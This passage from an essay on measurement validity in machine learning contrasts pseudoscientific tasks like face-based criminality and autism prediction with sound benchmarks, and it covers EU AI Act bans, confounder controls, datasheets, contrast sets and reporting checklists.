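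The difference is easier to see when a plain description of the labels replaces the ambitious word. "Measures reasoning" becomes "solves grade-school mathematics problems", which many people want software to do, while "detects criminals" becomes "tells police photographs from pictures on company websites", which hardly anyone needs. GermEval's ranking of applicants falls in between. Its plain description, "predicts the sum of someone's grades and IQ scores", refers to real records, but few people would use the sum.

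One can also argue that the two differ only in degree. A right answer is weaker evidence of reasoning if a model can find it through a shortcut, as simple word-counting classifiers partly did on nine of 19 benchmarks. Exams for people also rely on some knowledge of how people arrive at answers, and Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with other researchers that one can't simply give language models the same tests and read the scores the same way. Treating "reasoning" as a single inner quality that a score reveals is somewhat like how physiognomists treated character.

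The labels can be just as doubtful. When a benchmark tests whether a model's answers are harmless or morally sound, the label may be the rater's opinion, like the honesty ratings that strangers gave the portraits. The benchmark's labels are still somewhat better founded, because the raters can read the text that is supposed to be harmful, whereas the strangers never saw anyone lie.

Benchmarks with answers that anyone can check seem to differ in kind from pseudoscientific tasks. They do test something, even if "reasoning" may be too grand a name for it. Benchmarks whose labels are opinions differ from pseudoscientific tasks in degree, depending on how much the raters could see and whether they were judging what the benchmark is named after.

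Using criminality prediction as a benchmark for ranking models would not justify the task. ImageNot suggests that photographs of convicts might rank network designs quite well, even if the labels are not valid measures of criminality. But photographs of cleats would rank them equally well without labeling anyone a criminal.

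## How to frame a task and build its dataset

Carelessly collected data may have little effect on a ranking of network designs, but it can invalidate a claim about people. If every honest person in a dataset posed for a charity's photographer and every dishonest one was filmed by a security camera, no later analysis of that dataset can separate honesty from how the pictures were taken. Researchers therefore have to make most of the important decisions before they collect any data.

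The procedure is easiest to follow for a task that could plausibly work. Suppose a haulage company wants a camera in the cab that warns drivers when they are too sleepy to drive safely.

### Before collecting data

The company first has to define sleepiness. Drivers can feel tired, go eighteen hours without sleep or react slowly, and one doesn't always imply the others. Slow reactions cause crashes, so the company might define sleepiness by late reactions to hazards. Bean and colleagues recommend that a definition also state what it excludes. A driver reading a phone also reacts late, so the company should exclude distraction and record it separately. Otherwise, a model could score well by detecting phones instead of sleepiness.

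Next, the company should explain why the video would show sleepiness. Sleepy people blink slowly and their eyelids droop, and a camera can record both. The explanation can be incomplete, but it has to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong, unlike "faces reflect character." If the eyelid explanation is right, a model shown only the driver's eyes will do nearly as well as one shown the whole cab.

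The company should then list other reasons why a model might score well. Drivers are sleepier at night, when the picture is darker, so a model could score well by detecting darkness. The drivers with the longest shifts may also be older or wear glasses. The company can control for each of these factors during collection or test for it afterwards, but this is much easier if it identifies them before collecting the data.

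It also helps to decide in advance which result would count against the idea. The company could agree to drop the idea if the camera predicts late reactions no better than the time of day and the hours since the driver's last break. Without this commitment, people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to call almost any score encouraging.

Finally, the company has to ask whether it should build the camera at all. Even an accurate one could do harm if managers used it to sack tired drivers instead of changing their shifts. The answer depends on who will use the output and what happens to the people it misjudges. Andrews and colleagues mention a tool, marketed to defence contractors, that supposedly predicts "terrorism" and "bingo playing". A mistake about terrorism could ruin someone's life, while one about bingo hardly matters. If the answer is clearly no, the company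 can skip the other steps.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans companies and public bodies from selling or using certain AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the bans, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. Three of the bans cover tasks like those that critics call pseudoscientific.

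| Article | Banned | Not covered by the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(f), emotion | Inferring people's emotions at work or in educational institutions. The Commission limits this to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm | Medical and safety uses, customers' emotions, and physical states such as pain and fatigue |
| 5(1)(d), crime | Predicting the risk that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime |
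| 5(1)(g), biometric categorisation | Sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or philosophy, sex life, sexual orientation or membership of a trade union | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including for law enforcement, and inferring traits that are not on the list |

The ban on inferring emotions also protects job applicants. A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but this ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' anger. Counting a newsreader's smiles is legal because a smile is only an expression, but concluding that an employee is happy is illegal. The haulage company's camera would be allowed, since fatigue isn't an emotion. If the company used it to find out whether drivers liked their jobs, it would break the law.

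The important word in the ban on crime prediction is "solely". A police force can't escape the ban by adding a token extra fact, because the Commission expects any other evidence to be substantial and meaningful. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example very close to Wu and Zhang's study: police predictions of criminal behaviour based only on biometric data, such as facial features.

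The ban on biometric categorisation covers sexual orientation and political opinions, the two traits Kosinski is best known for predicting, but not personality, intelligence, honesty or autism. An employer who screened applicants' portraits for honesty might therefore fall outside all three bans, unless the software worked by inferring emotions or intentions. The product could still be illegal under data protection or discrimination law. The Act also treats emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools as high-risk, so makers of these systems will have to meet further requirements.

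The Act gives researchers much more freedom. It exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on sale. The testing exemption doesn't cover trials in real-world conditions, such as testing face recognition on volunteers at a street carnival. A university could probably repeat most of the disputed face studies without breaking the Act, so researchers still have to decide for themselves whether to attempt a task.

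The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

### Collecting the data

The company's definition determines where it should get the labels. It can put drivers in a simulator, make hazards appear and time the drivers' reactions. It should record who or what produced each label, when, and under which instructions.

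Labels that already exist in the data need particular care. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) discusses sarcasm datasets that rely on the hashtag "#sarcasm". Posters add the hashtag themselves, but nobody knows how many sarcastic posts lack it. If a dataset labels those posts as sincere, a model that recognises the sarcasm will be marked wrong. If people have to judge the examples, researchers should keep every rating as well as the average. An average of 3 out of 5 can mean that all the raters gave a face a 3, or that half gave it a 1 and the other half a 5.

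Participants should consent to the recording and to the purpose of the research. Consent is mainly a matter of respect, but it also improves the data, because researchers who know who the participants are can check a label later. Nobody could do that for the children whose photographs were used in the retracted autism papers.

All the classes should come from the same sources. If the company filmed sleepy drivers at a depot at night and alert volunteers in an office, a model could learn to recognise the office instead of sleepiness. It would do better to invite the same 200 drivers twice, once after a normal night's sleep and once after a short one, in random order and at the same time of day. Most drivers would then react late on one visit and promptly on the other, so glasses, beards and face shape would be of little use for telling the classes apart.

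A small calculation shows how much randomisation can help. Suppose that the company has two cameras, and that camera A records 90% of the clips with late reactions but only 10% of the others. A model that recognises nothing but the camera has an AUC of

1/2 + (0.90 − 0.10)/2 = 0.90

If a coin toss decides which camera films each session, the expected AUC of such a model falls to 0.50. The coin toss also balances differences nobody has noticed, such as dust on one lens.

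Researchers can't randomly assign someone's age, so they have to match people on such factors instead. Matching only controls for the factors that researchers have thought of. It can also remove the signal they are looking for, as it would if the company matched sleepy and alert clips by how slowly the drivers blinked.

### What a datasheet can't detect

People often keep using a dataset after its makers have lost interest in it, and they need to know how it was made. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, a document in which the makers answer standard questions about its purpose and contents, how they collected and labelled the data, and what others should or shouldn't use it for. Paullada and colleagues cite research showing that this information is often missing, for example in face datasets that don't properly explain how the race and gender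 labels were assigned.

If the Kaggle autism photographs had come with an accurate datasheet, researchers could have read that the pictures of autistic children came from websites about autism and that nobody had confirmed a diagnosis. Those facts would have been enough for a careful researcher to reject the dataset.

But a datasheet contains only what its writer knows and chooses to disclose. Hospital staff probably wouldn't think to mention that their X-ray markers differ from another hospital's, and they might not know that two scanners leave different traces. A datasheet also can't establish that the target exists. If strangers rated 10,000 portraits for honesty, a datasheet could accurately and completely describe the raters' pay, instructions and levels of agreement, and the labels would still not record honesty.

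### Testing before publication

The company can now test the explanation it wrote down at the start. It should train one model on the video with the eyes blacked out and another only on the time of day and the hours since the last break. If either does about as well as the full model, drooping eyelids are not the main reason for the score.

The company should also run a negative control that is open to the same confounders as the real task but lacks the mechanism. For example, it could ask a model to guess the week in which each clip was filmed, which a change in the lighting might reveal but eyelids wouldn't. If the model succeeds, the company needs to check that late reactions are spread evenly over the weeks. Shuffling the labels at random, as Wu and Zhang did, can't expose confounders such as the camera or the source of a photograph, because random labels have no connection to them.

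If the company splits its clips at random into training and test sets, the same drivers will appear in both, and a model can score well by memorizing which drivers tend to react late. The company should instead put all of a driver's clips in the same set. If it has ten depots, it should also train on nine and test on the tenth, repeating this until it has tested on every depot. The worst of the ten results is often more informative than the average, because a new customer may resemble the worst depot. Another team should then test the finished model on its own drivers with its own cameras.

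Developers of language model benchmarks can also check their results against those of other benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models more alike than benchmarks for different concepts. Benchmarks for the same aspect of safety often agreed only weakly, and benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability.

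The check can also show that a benchmark has the wrong name. BBQ is a set of questions meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy scores rank models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. Desai and colleagues add that these scores are often the only measure of bias that companies report for new models. They acknowledge that when two benchmarks disagree, it is hard to tell which is at fault, or whether they measure different but equally reasonable versions of the concept, because hardly anyone has validated any of these benchmarks.

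The last task is to word the claim so that every part of it corresponds to something the company measured. For example, the company could write, "In a simulator, for drivers from ten depots, our camera predicted late reactions better than the time of day did." "Our camera detects fatigue" is too broad.

### Contrast sets

Researchers can also test a model with contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020. They take a test example and make small changes to it by hand, usually so that the right answer changes. Suppose that a model has to say whether a sentence correctly describes a photograph of two dogs asleep on a sofa. A contrast set might be:

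- "Two dogs are asleep on the sofa." (true)
- "Two dogs are asleep under the sofa." (false)
- "Three dogs are asleep on the sofa." (false)
- "Two dogs are awake on the sofa." (false)

A model that only checks whether the picture contains dogs and a sofa will label all four sentences true. The strictest scoring gives credit only if the model gets all four right. Random guessing gets half the sentences right on average, but gets the whole set right only one time in 16.

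Gevers and colleagues warn that editing an example can change the problem's logic or its right answer even when the edit is meant to be superficial, so a person has to check every edit.

Trying to write a contrast set is also a quick way to test whether a task makes sense. Anyone can edit a sentence about dogs to make it false. Predicting dishonesty from portraits fails the test, because nobody knows how to edit a portrait so that the person in it becomes dishonest.

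### A remedy that went wrong

Tests that penalise one shortcut can create another. Paullada and colleagues give the example of VQA-CP, a version of VQA, which is a dataset of questions about pictures. Models had learned to answer many of VQA's questions without using the picture, by giving the most common answer to that type of question. VQA-CP redistributes VQA's examples between the training and test sets so that the common answers differ between the two.

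This penalised models that repeated the more common training answer, but it rewarded models that gave the rarer one. Suppose the answer to questions starting "Is there a" is "yes" 80% of the time in training and "no" 80% of the time in the test. A model that always answers "no" will score 80% on these test questions without seeing the pictures. In 2020, Teney and colleagues found that many published methods relied on knowledge of how the makers had rearranged the data. Researchers had also used the test set to choose between versions of their models, which gave them another way to fit its quirks.

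Rearranging the data is still reasonable, but researchers shouldn't rely on a single predictable change. It would be safer to use several test sets in which the common answers shift in different ways, including one in which they don't shift. A model that uses the pictures should do well on all of them, but one that reverses the common answers will fail wherever those answers stay the same. Researchers should also choose their final model before seeing any test results.

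### Do checklists change practice?

Few people will remember all of this while they are finishing a paper, so researchers have turned it into checklists. Bean and colleagues drew up one for benchmarks of language models after reviewing 445 of them. It has eight parts:

1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Measure that and nothing else.
3. Choose representative examples.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
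5. Prepare for models that have seen the questions in training.
6. Compare models with proper statistics.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures its target.

Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. A model can fail one of these problems by reasoning badly or by getting a multiplication wrong, so they suggest letting it answer with an expression such as "17 × 23", which the scoring software would then work out. They also warn against reusing an exam that students sit without calculators, because its numbers are chosen to be easy to handle and a good score wouldn't show how a model performs on large ones. They advise researchers to publish the completed checklist and explain every item they skipped.

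*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for papers that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items. Authors have to name the population their claim covers, explain where the labels came from, and justify treating the data as representative of that population. They have to deal with duplicates between the training and test data, show that every input is legitimate for the task, and say where they don't expect their findings to hold. Anyone who completed the checklist truthfully for the Kaggle autism photographs would have found it hard to claim that a child can be diagnosed from a photograph.

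Some evidence suggests that checklists change what authors report. Kapoor and colleagues note that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, came with code and data in 2018. The share rose to over 75% after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, but it also adopted a new policy on sharing code that year, so the checklist may not explain the whole increase. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) says that a medical checklist called CONSORT led to more complete reports of clinical trials.

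The results for language research are weaker. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found signs that authors reported more after conferences introduced a checklist, but progress then seems to have stalled. At two conferences in 2021, 77% of the reviewers who gave feedback found the checklist at least somewhat useful, compared with 34% at NeurIPS in 2019 who called a similar checklist useful for judging a paper.

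All of this evidence is about reporting, and an author can fully report a bad study. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that someone who invented their results could fill in REFORMS as easily as anyone else. In one study that Kapoor and colleagues cite, researchers promised in 1,792 medical papers to share their data on request, but failed to do so for 93% of them. Checklists probably work best against honest oversights, such as forgetting to look for duplicates. They would work better if reviewers checked a few of the answers, starting with where the labels came from.

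### Do autistic children's faces differ?

Some clinical studies report slight differences between the faces of autistic and non-autistic children, but the machine-learning studies can't confirm them because they used photographs of children whose diagnoses were unknown or took the two groups' photographs from different places. A better study would test only whether face shape differs, on average, between children who receive an autism diagnosis and other children whom doctors refer for the same assessment.

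**Sample.** Ten hospitals could invite every child aged six to nine whom doctors refer for an autism assessment, until they have 1,000 children with a diagnosis and 1,000 without. Both groups would then have been referred for the same reason. The second group would be unlike children in general, since many would have other developmental conditions. The hospitals should therefore also invite 500 children who come in with minor injuries, such as sprains, and assess them in the same way. Parents would have to consent and children agree, and both should be able to withdraw later.

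**Diagnosis.** Two clinicians should assess each child separately by the same standard procedure, without seeing any analysis of the face. If they disagree, the researchers should report the case as uncertain instead of forcing it into a group. Every child should also have a genetic test, because some genetic conditions, such as fragile X syndrome, change the face and make autism more likely. Suppose 5% of the autistic children have a recognisable condition of this kind and none of the others do. A model that detects only that condition will have an AUC of 0.5 + 0.05/2 = 0.525, which someone could mistake for weak evidence that autism in general is visible in the face.

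**Photography.** The hospitals should scan each child in three dimensions before the assessment, when nobody knows the result. They should all use the same equipment, and software can later turn every head to the same angle. Expressions are harder to control because autistic children may find it more difficult to sit still or relax their faces for a camera. Several scans of each child would show how much the expression varies. The researchers should also report how many children in each group couldn't complete a scan. If many more autistic children couldn't, those who did might not be typical of autistic children.

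**Controls.** Doctors diagnose autism more often in boys. If 80% of the autistic children and 50% of the others are boys, a model that detects only sex will have an AUC of 0.65. The researchers should therefore match the groups on sex, age, ancestry and hospital. They should also record weight and medication, since some medicines prescribed to autistic children cause weight gain, which changes the face. As a partial-input baseline, they can train a model on these variables without the scans. As a negative control, each hospital can randomly assign children to one of two scanning rooms. If a model can predict the room from the scans, the equipment is leaving traces in them.

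**Test.** The researchers should train on nine hospitals and test on the tenth, in turn. With *n* children in each group and an AUC near 0.5, the margin of error is roughly

± 0.8/√n

or about 0.025 for 1,000 children per group. With only 25 per group, it would be 0.16, too wide to distinguish a weak signal from none. They could announce in advance that if the whole interval falls below 0.55, they will conclude that facial shape carries at most a trace of information about the diagnosis.

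Suppose that the AUC is 0.60, that the baselines and controls reveal no problems, and that a team in another country gets the same result. The researchers could then say that the faces of diagnosed children differ slightly on average from those of other referred children of the same age, but not why. If the diagnosed children's faces also differed in the same way from those of the injured children, that would support the broader claim that autistic children's faces differ from those of children in general.

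Neither result would justify diagnosing anyone by their face. In a group of 10,000 children, 100 of them autistic, a model with an AUC of 0.60 that is set to flag 5% of the non-autistic children would flag 495 of them and about 10 of the autistic children. This assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

The benefit is so small that it is reasonable to ask whether anyone should do the study. It might help researchers understand how the face and brain develop together in the womb, but a company could also use a positive result to advertise a worthless screening app. Before anyone is scanned, autistic people and their families should have a say in whether the study goes ahead.

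### The cost

A study like this is expensive. If each clinician needs three hours per child, assessing 2,500 children twice would take 15,000 hours, or almost nine years of one person's full-time work, whereas downloading the Kaggle photographs took minutes. Requiring such studies could shut out small laboratories and discourage people from exploring new ideas. Salaudeen and colleagues also consider it impractical to build a separate evaluation for every claim people might want to make about a model.

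The objection is fair for some steps. Even checking that published code works can take a long time. Kapoor and colleagues describe two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results in 12 papers from the Fragile Families Challenge, and succeeded with seven.

But the steps that would have stopped the worst studies are among the quickest and least expensive. Defining the target, listing rival explanations and asking where the labels came from might take a few days. Training a model on photographs with the faces blacked out requires little beyond the computer time the original model needed, and software such as Cajas and colleagues' ShortKit-ML is free. Recruiting through clinics also saves money, since 2,000 of the 2,500 children would need an assessment anyway.

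The demands should also depend on the claim. A researcher who only wants to compare two network designs doesn't need clinical diagnoses. A company that predicts ad clicks can skip many of the checks, because it will learn within hours whether its predictions were right. Kapoor and colleagues likewise let authors and reviewers decide which items of REFORMS apply to a study. Someone with a small budget can still publish exploratory work if they describe it as such, for example as a test of whether a network can tell two collections of web pictures apart.

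The expensive steps are necessary when a paper makes a claim about people that others may act on, such as that a photograph can diagnose autism. Researchers who skip these steps create problems for other people, such as the editors who had to investigate and retract dozens of papers based on the Kaggle autism photographs. A team that can't afford to confirm its diagnoses can make a smaller claim or work with a clinic that already has confirmed diagnoses.
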